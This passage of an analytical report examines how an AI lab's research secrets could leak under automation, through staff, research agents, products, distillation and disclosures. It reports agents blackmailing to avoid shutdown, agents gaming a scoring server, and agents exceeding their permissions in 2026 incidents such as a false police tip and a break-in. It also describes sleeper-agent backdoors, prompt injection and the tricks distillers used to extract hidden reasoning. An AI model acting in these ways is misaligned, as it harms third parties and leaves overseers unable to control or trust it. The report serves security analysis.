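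Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a form of extortion in which the adversary asks an employee for a seemingly trivial favour, then reveals that it was a serious offence and threatens to report them unless they keep cooperating. Such methods take time and attention for each target, so an intelligence service can't easily use them on 2,000 people. But it could study all 100 members of a small group individually if it could find out who they were.

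### People who leave for a rival

Ordinary job changes are likely to matter more than spies. Suppose 100 people have access and each has a 2% chance of moving to a competitor within a year. The chance that at least one moves is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If each has a 10% chance, the lab should expect to lose ten of them to competitors every year. Both rates are invented, but 2% would be very low for an industry in which the founders of leading labs have often come from other leading labs.

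According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, former employees may share what they know out of ideology, to get ahead at a competitor, or by accident, and may not realise that a familiar way of working is proprietary. The researchers recommend confidentiality agreements, screening when people leave, and clear warnings about what they may not share. These measures should work reasonably well against someone who copies files, but it is much harder to stop a person from knowing which of two approaches is worth trying.

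Court cases show the same limitation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 indictment in which American prosecutors accused a Chinese national of uploading a major technology firm's technical information before leaving to start a company. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files while preparing to join OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. Apple's more recent suit against OpenAI concerns what candidates allegedly revealed during hiring. A company can show a judge records of uploads and copied files, but there are no such records of the judgement and experience that departing staff take with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a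 competitor.

Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such bonuses can make sense even if the employer mainly wants what the person knows, because at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a year's worth of new techniques would save roughly $640 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion.

Automation could push these offers up or down. A rival whose own agents do the research has less need to hire people for their labor. But if 100 people know what 2,000 used to know, each is a much more valuable source, and rivals have fewer people to bid for.

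Faster research does make a departing employee's knowledge go out of date sooner. Suppose a lab pays people who leave to wait a year before joining a competitor. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the techniques they remember would by then require 2.8 times as much computing power as the lab's newest ones. If progress were twice as fast, the factor would be eight. The rival would still learn the techniques the leader was using a year earlier, so the leader would be no further ahead in time, but the same one-year lead would give it a larger advantage in computing efficiency.

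### What each remaining person would know

Counting the people with access overstates how much a lab gains by restricting it. Dean's definition treats someone who can see a tenth of the secrets the same as someone who can see all of them, and the people a lab keeps are likely to be those who need broad access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people each know 15% of a lab's important insights, so an average of 300 people know each one. After automation, 100 people remain. Each knows 75% of the insights because they direct whole programmes of research, so an average of 75 people know each one. The lab has cut its headcount by a factor of 20, but the number of people who could leak a given insight has fallen only by a factor of four. Anyone who leaves for a rival also takes five times as large a share of the lab's insights.

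Staff can probably memorise many of today's important insights, but agents' discoveries may consist of thousands of small adjustments to code and data that together make a large difference and that no person could memorise. If so, departing managers would take a smaller part of the lab's advantage with them than departing researchers do now.

Overseers, managers and departing staff would still know the outlines of a discovery. A research director may be unable to write down a new training method in detail but remember that it halved costs, roughly how it works, and which three promising alternatives failed. Knowing what failed would help a rival avoid wasting computing power on the same ideas. A short description is also more useful to a company with its own research agents, which can work out the missing details.

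People who lose access still know how things stood on their last day with it. In Dean's forecast, about 1,900 employees are cut off within a year or so, some because the lab fires them. Moving the others to unrelated teams might keep them away from rivals for a while, but a lab can't hold on to people who find their new work dull.

These people's knowledge may also be unusually useful. Having just automated a leading lab's research, they would know how to divide a project among agents, which tasks agents do badly and how to check the results. A competitor a year behind in automation would probably value that more than any single training trick. OpenAI's rehiring of Lilian Weng suggests that labs already compete for people with relevant experience. Automation could therefore cause a burst of leakage at the start, before the benefits of a smaller group appear.

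### Overseers who do not understand

Human overseers could stay in charge without becoming a source of leaks if agents' discoveries became too complicated or numerous for people to follow. The overseers would then have little to pass on. They could approve a training run because the test results looked good, without knowing why.

Some of this is already happening. Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They also cite a recent trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. OpenAI has warned that people could lose practical control of AI development if they no longer understand the research they are supposed to oversee.

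A lab that relied on its staff's ignorance would be taking that risk. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing human reviewers by planting flaws in agents' work, such as a back door hidden in code, and counting how many the reviewers miss. They suggest a similar test, using deliberately flawed proposals, for the people who approve major decisions. A reviewer who reliably passes has to understand the work in some depth, which makes that reviewer worth recruiting.

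Overseers' ignorance may also protect a lab's discoveries less than it appears to. An overseer who doesn't understand a result can usually ask an agent to explain it, and a good explanation of a new method might fit on a page. Unless the lab stops overseers from asking, they can learn almost anything they are entitled to supervise, even in the week before they resign.

A lab could split the work so that each overseer understands one area thoroughly and knows little about the rest. That would limit what any one of them could reveal after leaving. Somebody would still have to decide how to divide computing power between the areas and whether the combined system is safe to train, and they probably couldn't do either well without knowing what each area had found.

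## Leaks through the AI research agents themselves

An overseer who doesn't understand a discovery can ask an agent to explain it, and so can anyone else who gets access to the agent. Automated research therefore stays secret only if unauthorized people can't get answers from the agents or read what they write. How much the agents could reveal depends on what the project writes down.

### What an automated project leaves behind

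In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small but complete research problem. The agents' task, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, was to work on training a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. This problem is easy to score. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

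Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded versions of their code to a shared store. The researchers kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

Human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed. They may remember the failures or mention them to a colleague, but often nobody writes them down. Wen and colleagues say their agents recorded every negative result and unsuccessful setting by default. They think these logs could keep later researchers from repeating the same failures and serve as training data for future agents.

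Much of a lab's unwritten know-how would then become text. That would make it easier to protect in some ways, because a lab can encrypt text, restrict who opens it and record everyone who does. But text is also much easier to copy whole than a researcher's memory. A rival that obtained the forum, the code and the logs would get everything about a project, including the dead ends, rather than only what a hired researcher remembers, and could train its own agents on it.

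The discoveries in this experiment were also compact. The methods grew more complicated at first, but later the scores kept rising while complexity barely changed. Wen and colleagues call most of the ideas simple and intuitive, and they outline each of five methods in at most a few dozen lines. Someone who saw one of those outlines could probably reproduce the method. Agents might one day find improvements too intricate to memorise, however.

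The outline might not help a rival much, however. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted it badly, but also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with. A rival with different models might do no better. The full logs would probably be more useful than the outline, because the rival could use them to work out which conditions the method depends on.

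### Motives and mistakes

Agents seem to have fewer reasons to leak than people do, but some tests suggest that they can act on motives of their own. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described simulations in which models worked as agents inside fictional companies. In one, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In others, models passed confidential information to a competitor. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but its follow-up work still describes models that pursue their own aims against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. None of this shows a standing wish to tell rivals how a lab trains its models, but a lab can't assume that its agents will always follow its secrecy rules.

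A more ordinary danger is an agent that tries too hard to finish its task. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the sandboxes and had the agents submit their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. The agents recovered some of the answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not foreseen this or the other ways the agents cheated, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat.

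The barriers between a lab's compartments could fail in the same way. An agent that needs a restricted result from another project might infer it from a system it is allowed to query. The result would still be inside the lab, but it would also be in the agent's notes, which the lab's access rules may not cover.

### How a lab's own models can pass on research

A coding assistant is most useful when it can read a lab's whole codebase, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it may then show restricted methods to employees who can't open the files themselves. For example, an employee might start writing a function and the assistant might complete it with another team's secret technique. The employee may not realise that it is secret. An intruder using an ordinary employee's account could ask for such techniques deliberately.

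An assistant that answers questions across the whole lab could undo most of the benefit of restricting access to fewer people. If a lab restricts its insights to 100 people but lets 2,000 employees question an assistant that has read everything, all 2,000 have access in practice. The natural safeguard is to let the assistant retrieve only what the person asking is allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include similar controls in the third of their five security levels, where the lab's login system enforces the boundaries between compartments and monitors flag unusual flows of information across them. But permission checks won't help much if the lab has already trained the assistant on the restricted code, because the assistant may be able to reproduce it without opening a file. The lab would then need separate assistants for its most sensitive compartments.

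Outsiders can exploit assistants too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which an attacker could get GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, to reveal source code and access keys from private projects. The technique, called prompt injection, works when a model follows an attacker's text as if it were legitimate instructions. Research agents are exposed to it because they read papers, web pages and code by strangers. Spies can also draw secrets out of human researchers through friendly conversation, but a lab's agents are often copies of one model, so wording that fools one of them may fool thousands.

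At the fourth security level, developers doing sensitive work stop using assistants that send data to outside companies. That would be a sacrifice for most firms, but a leading AI developer can run its own model instead.

Poisoning training data is a slower and more difficult route. An adversary plants examples in material the lab will use for training, and the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. It then copies insights to a less secure location or hides them in text that leaves the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that security staff at leading AI companies worry about this. As evidence that it could work, they cite Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model inserted security flaws into its code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

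However, Anthropic's researchers controlled that model's training. An outside adversary would have to get the examples past the lab's filters, choose a trigger the model would encounter, and find a way to collect what it released. Bribing an employee would often be easier. A lab can check where its data comes from, but it probably can't find every planted example, so restricting where the model's output can go is a more dependable safeguard. The RAND framework includes software that blocks suspicious transfers of sensitive data and, at the fourth level, a physical separation between the most sensitive systems and the public internet. A lab that trains new agents on old agents' logs would also have to check those logs, because a poisoned record could pass the behaviour on to the new agents.

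A lab could also leak its research through a product, with no adversary involved. Suppose it trains a model on its design notes, test results and agents' logs to make the model better at AI research, then sells access to it. A customer who asks how to train a language model cheaply might get an answer based on the lab's secret work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't list this as a separate attack, but their second security level guards against it by having the lab review any use of sensitive research as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same protected environment as the research.

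Under that rule, a lab can't sell the models that learn most from its own discoveries. It would have to train a separate version for customers, which would lack whatever skill the logs add. A lab that needs revenue may be tempted to remove only the obviously secret passages from the logs and sell a model trained on the rest. If that model revealed a secret, customers would have trouble telling it from a plausible guess, which limits the damage. But even if the model never describes a method, a rival could acquire some of its skill by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation.

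### The incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, agents from leading labs acted on outside systems without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, or got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

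According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In the Philadelphia case, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website on July 18. The police learned of it almost 12 weeks later, when Anthropic told them.

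More serious cases had come to light over the summer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a system of autonomous agents broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the agents, but the Associated Press later linked the attack to OpenAI. At the end of July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

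The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour from Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which is no longer its standard practice, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. This rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary research agent would misbehave.

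Neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face reported that any lab's research insights had escaped. In these incidents, the agents mostly got into other people's systems, and the known harm was to the owners of those systems. But the incidents show that an agent can send text outside the lab without anyone there intending it, and that the people affected may not find out for months. A research agent could disclose a training method in the same way by typing a detailed question into a search engine while trying to do its job.

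### Watching agents and cutting them off

A lab can monitor its agents far more closely than its employees, because it can search the agents' transcripts but not everything its researchers say to their friends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

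Labs can also intervene while an agent is working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier model that checks whether an agent is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar system could detect attempts to send research out of the lab.

But complete records only help if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set the scan had overlooked, searched it, and found the incident. Leaked research would probably be harder to find than these incidents, because a search can pick out web addresses, while a sentence that reveals a training method may look much like everything else a research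 agent writes.

Rare failures also add up when there are so many agents. Pistillo and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Suppose, using invented rates, that one transcript in ten million would send an insight outside the lab and that monitors stop 99% of those. An insight would still get out every 10 to 20 weeks on average.

Cutting off internet access deals with the problem more directly. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has done this for its internal evaluations. An agent with no connection can't fill in a form on a stranger's website or type a secret into a search engine. The difficulty is making sure that it has no connection. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration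 mistake had put it online. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests in its own sandbox system and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used several configuration mistakes, but none led to a breach of outside systems.

Some traditional defences against spies are also easier to use with agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "canary traps" at their fourth level. The lab gives each person or group a slightly different version of a secret, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Software could prepare a different version for each of thousands of agents. The changes would have to be harmless, though, or the agents would waste experiments on a faulty recipe. The lab could also make each agent's working copy expire when its task ends, which it can't do with a person's memory.

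### What isolation costs

Research agents without internet access can't look up a new paper or download a tool. A lab could partly solve this by copying public papers and software onto its isolated network, but it would have to check them for hidden instructions. The agents' results also have to leave that network if the lab wants to use them in a product.

Security work also takes time away from research, so a lab that does it to protect its discoveries gives up some of the speed that makes automation valuable. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, besides pausing some training, Anthropic moved teams onto security work and required each team to meet set criteria before returning to its previous job.

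Limiting what each agent knows may also slow the research itself. In an illustration by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. The team that owns the recipe gives her a summary and keeps the recipe to itself. But when Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings, the agents did best with a full copy of everyone's findings in every sandbox. In the other two, agents had to query a central collection and missed useful results they wouldn't have known to ask for.

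These preliminary tests compared ways of searching shared findings, so they can't show how much research would suffer if a lab withheld findings altogether. The main experiment was more favorable to compartmentalization. Its nine agents made faster progress when the researchers gave each a different starting direction, because otherwise they converged on the same few ideas. A lab can probably divide up the work without slowing research much, but stopping the agents from reading one another's results may slow it more.

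Monitoring creates a further risk. To catch leaks, a lab has to keep what its agents write and give some system access to every compartment to search it. The risk also depends on where that system runs. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It ran them on its own infrastructure, at first because commercial models had refused to process the attack data, and found that this also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company. An AI lab could likewise examine its research logs in-house, and delete old ones to limit what a thief could take. But deleting them would destroy the record of failed experiments that Wen and colleagues want to use for training future agents.

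## What products, papers and announcements give away

A lab can isolate its research agents and guard their logs, but it still has to sell products and impress investors to pay for its chips. Rivals can study anything a lab sells or announces, whether people or agents did the research behind it.

### What outsiders can learn from a released model

Rivals learn from a release that a result is possible, and that alone can save them a lot of money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival can think of ten ways to build a new ability, and each costs $50 million to test. There is a 20% chance that exactly one works and an 80% chance that none does. If one works, the rival will find it in an average of 5.5 attempts, for $275 million. If none does, it will spend $500 million finding that out. On average the search costs $455 million and succeeds one time in five, so each success costs almost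 $2.3 billion. Once another lab sells a product that uses one of the ten methods, the rival knows the search will succeed, and the average cost of a success falls to $275 million.

The product's behaviour can narrow the search further. If the rival rules out seven of the ten methods by using the product for a few weeks, it needs only two attempts on average, which cost $100 million.

Speed and price give rougher hints. Chips have to read the active parts of a model each time it produces another piece of text, so a slow, expensive model is probably large. But a fast model might be small, run on better chips or use speculative decoding, and a low price might mean the developer is selling at a loss. In spring 2026, it became public that Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos was larger and more expensive than the company's Opus models. Mowshowitz, in *AI #162* (2026), quotes the forecaster Peter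 Wildeford, who guessed that Anthropic had expanded the first and largest stage of training and left the later stages much as they were. Such a guess might help a rival decide where to use its computing power, but it doesn't reveal any technique.

Products also make distillation possible. A rival can train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers and gain much of that model's ability, even without knowing how the other lab produced it.

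Copying an ability is worth less than learning the method behind it. A rival that copies this year's best coding model can't copy anything better until the next release, whereas one that learns the training method might overtake the inventor. But using the product may not reveal the method. If research agents found a way to halve the cost of training, the resulting model could give the same answers as one trained the old way, so questioning it would not reveal how the cost was cut.

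### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem before answering. It also published charts in which scores kept rising with more of this training and more time to think. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But its announcement included several complete examples, and customers could see how much hidden reasoning the model produced because OpenAI charged them for it.

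The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, 69 days after o1-preview. On January 20, 2025, it released DeepSeek-R1, along with the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model's release date with that of the first closed model that scored as well. It puts R1 130 days behind, which is the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

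In the paper, DeepSeek's researchers described an experimental model called R1-Zero. They started from a language model that DeepSeek had already built and gave it maths and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem. The program gave each attempt a reward for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format, and the researchers compared each reward with those of the rest of the group:

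advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one attempt in a group of four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but its answers grew longer as it trained. Its accuracy on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74.4% scored by an early version of o1.

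R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1 itself, the researchers first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, then trained it on about 800,000 more examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. They also reported that scoring each step of the reasoning separately had failed for them, as had a kind of search that game-playing programs use. A product rarely reveals failed attempts like these.

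In the same paper, the researchers used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models by imitation, without any reinforcement learning. One of these models scored 72.6% on the maths competition, while a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%. Imitation was the better way to make a small model good at maths, and a developer could use it without understanding how R1 had learned to reason.

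DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's release of o1-preview that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning and that long answers were worth the extra computation, but not how to reward attempts or which problems to use. It had already been working along these lines, and had published its method of comparing attempts within a group in February 2024, seven months before the release.

American officials give distillation more of the credit. According to a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek has run an organised distillation campaign since at least late 2024 and used the results to train R1 and another model, V3. But at least eight of the 12 American models the agencies list came out after January 2025, so they can only have helped with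 later versions, and o1 is not on the list. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in a revised version of their paper that they had not deliberately put synthetic data into the base model's training, although the web pages they collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

Distillation may well have improved R1's general abilities, but the evidence that it supplied the reasoning method is weak. More likely, a capable rival was already close and learned from OpenAI's release which of its own projects to back. A rival starting from nothing would presumably have taken much longer than 130 days.

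### Large-scale distillation in 2026

American developers began to publish figures on distillation early in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

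The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It gave these minimum figures for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
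| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek generated about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, and it peaked at almost three million exchanges a day.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these developers mostly reached it through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. They most wanted Claude's reasoning, because a model learns more from a record of each step than from an answer alone. Anthropic hides the full reasoning and sends back a coded reference to it, which customers' software can use to continue a conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full text in new sessions. Another developer made more than 12,000 test requests, each with a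 different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger attack.

Rivals can begin copying a new product almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Most of the time a rival needs to match a new product is therefore spent collecting enough data and training on it.

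Some of the campaigns went beyond imitation. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it could use the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning. Zhipu used Claude to filter training data and to judge what its own models wrote. A rival can build a product into its training method in this way and still learn nothing about how Anthropic trained Claude. (Alibaba also asked Claude for help with its AI research, which is a separate benefit from copying the model.)

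Anthropic's figures give the number of exchanges, not how much the other developers' models improved. The company competes with these developers and supports American controls on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress how much they copy. But the campaigns were big enough to matter. DeepSeek's researchers transferred a good deal of R1's ability to smaller models with 800,000 examples, and Alibaba had almost 190 times as many exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

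Developers can make distillation harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, and newer models stop new accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation to get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Customers who look suspicious have to prove their identity. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would still have left Alibaba with 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges. That might be plenty for teaching a model maths, but perhaps too few for long software tasks. A distiller that gets only summaries of the reasoning will also learn less from each exchange.

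NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that labs secretly make small changes to their models' answers when they suspect distillation. That would spoil the copied data, but honest customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers too.

A lab's defences also depend on what its competitors do. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's top model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

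### How far behind open models are

Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, while anyone can download the weights of an open model. Several of the developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation release open models, so the gap between the best closed and open models gives a rough idea of how quickly abilities spread, by copying or otherwise.

On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka found that it matched a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, a gap that had grown from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of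 the tasks that models can complete.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately. Copied models may also do worst on tasks that nobody thought to copy.

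The gap is wider in hacking too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu had tried and failed to copy Fable's hacking abilities for this model, so Anthropic's safeguards may partly explain the longer gap.

NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K3, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Comparing Moonshot with Amazon doesn't show that distillation is worth three months, because the companies differ in many other ways, including how much they care about having the best open model. The October defences aren't a clean test either, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three weeks later and had probably already finished most of its training.

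The gap in days hasn't obviously grown or shrunk. Raschka's figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. But if AI progress as a whole has sped up, a three-month lag now covers more improvement than it did in 2024, so the leaders could be getting further ahead in ideas even if their lead in time is steady.

### Papers, announcements and the law

Human researchers press labs to let them publish because publications build their reputations. Research agents don't need a reputation, so a lab that relied on them could stop publishing its methods without much risk that its staff would leave in protest.

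A lab that automated its research might still publish some of its discoveries. The nine Claude agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment had nothing to gain from credit, but people at Anthropic and elsewhere still published the results. Companies publish to impress customers, investors and governments, and to influence how the rest of the field approaches safety, and these reasons still apply when AI does the research.

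Companies also announce what their unreleased models can do. Mowshowitz reports that in spring 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved three more of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Around the same time, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round. Investors putting in that much money will want evidence that the research is going well, and a solved maths problem is unusually good evidence because outsiders can check the proof.

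Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and they can learn very little from a proof about how a developer trained the model that found it. But they learn from the announcement that the result is possible. In the invented example above, knowing this was worth more than all the other clues. It cut the cost of a success from almost $2.3 billion to $275 million, while studying the product saved another $175 million.

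A leading lab that stops publishing can still read what others publish. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a working method and listed attempts that failed, for OpenAI and everyone else to read, while OpenAI kept the details of o1 to itself. As long as some capable developers publish, a secretive lab can use their ideas while revealing few of its own.

The law requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they deploy. They must also give California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. American companies that sell shares to the public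 must tell investors about important risks, and Anthropic's warning about dramatic AI-driven acceleration appeared in a securities filing.

Keeping a model inside the company may not be enough to escape such laws. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some only proposals. In most of the texts, "deploy" could cover more than a public release, and some explicitly included internal use.

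These rules probably reveal few methods. California lets companies redact trade secrets, and a list of data sources doesn't explain how to train a model. The disclosures mostly describe what a lab's models can do and how dangerous they might be. A rival could still learn from a filing that automated research is working and decide to invest more in its own.

### Accidental releases

Companies also publish things by mistake. In spring 2026 Anthropic misconfigured the system that manages its website and exposed internal documents, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Outsiders learned the model's name, that it cost a lot to run, and that it scored dramatically higher than Opus in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. So before Anthropic had chosen to tell anyone, rivals knew that a larger model had produced a large improvement.

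Mowshowitz notes that a second leak in the same week exposed the full source code of Claude Code, the program that lets Claude read files, run commands and edit software on a customer's computer. The code doesn't contain Claude's weights or the recipe for training it. But an agent's performance depends partly on the program around the model, which controls what the model sees and which tools it can use, and the leak let rivals read exactly how that program works.

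Automating the research would not have prevented either leak, since neither came through a researcher. Agents could check websites and software packages for secrets before anyone publishes them, and might do so more thoroughly than people. But a lab whose agents write far more software will also publish far more of it, and a mistake in one package can expose everything in it.

### Keeping the best models inside

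A lab might avoid most of this by not releasing its best models. Stix and colleagues defined internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected this to become more common, because a model that can do AI research is most valuable to an AI company, and the leading company can use it to extend its lead. They thought some systems might only ever be used internally.

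Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) questioned 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others were academics. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

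The researchers disagreed more about whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the twenty whose answers were clear enough to classify, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave answers in between, for example that it would vary by company.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Another, raised in ten, was that computing power is scarce, and chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would otherwise cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. The risk that outsiders would copy or misuse the model came up in six interviews.

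The main reason on the other side was money, which also came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. In seven interviews, interviewees raised the possibility that governments would force access or require transparency. In six, they mentioned company culture and business models, and in four, the value of customers who know how to use AI in fields where the lab has no expertise. In three, researchers doubted that a lab could keep its advantage whatever it did, because staff would leave, spies would get in and others would make the same discoveries.

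These numbers are useful mainly as a guide to the arguments. Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, and those 25 were not a random sample. The counts also show how many people raised each reason but don't measure how strong they thought it was.

Labs' behavior in 2026 looks most like the answers in between. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public but sold Fable. In early December, the latest version of Fable ranked highest on Raschka's index among models the public could use. One interviewed researcher had made a similar prediction, that labs would train a large model, keep it to themselves, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

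However, the reason Anthropic gave for holding Mythos back was concern about the model's hacking abilities, not protecting research. It gave people who defend computer systems access first, so Mythos was never purely internal. Cost mattered too, and the leaked draft said that Anthropic was trying to make the model much more efficient before any general release. A lab that restricts a model because it is dangerous or expensive may well release it once it has better safeguards or cheaper chips.

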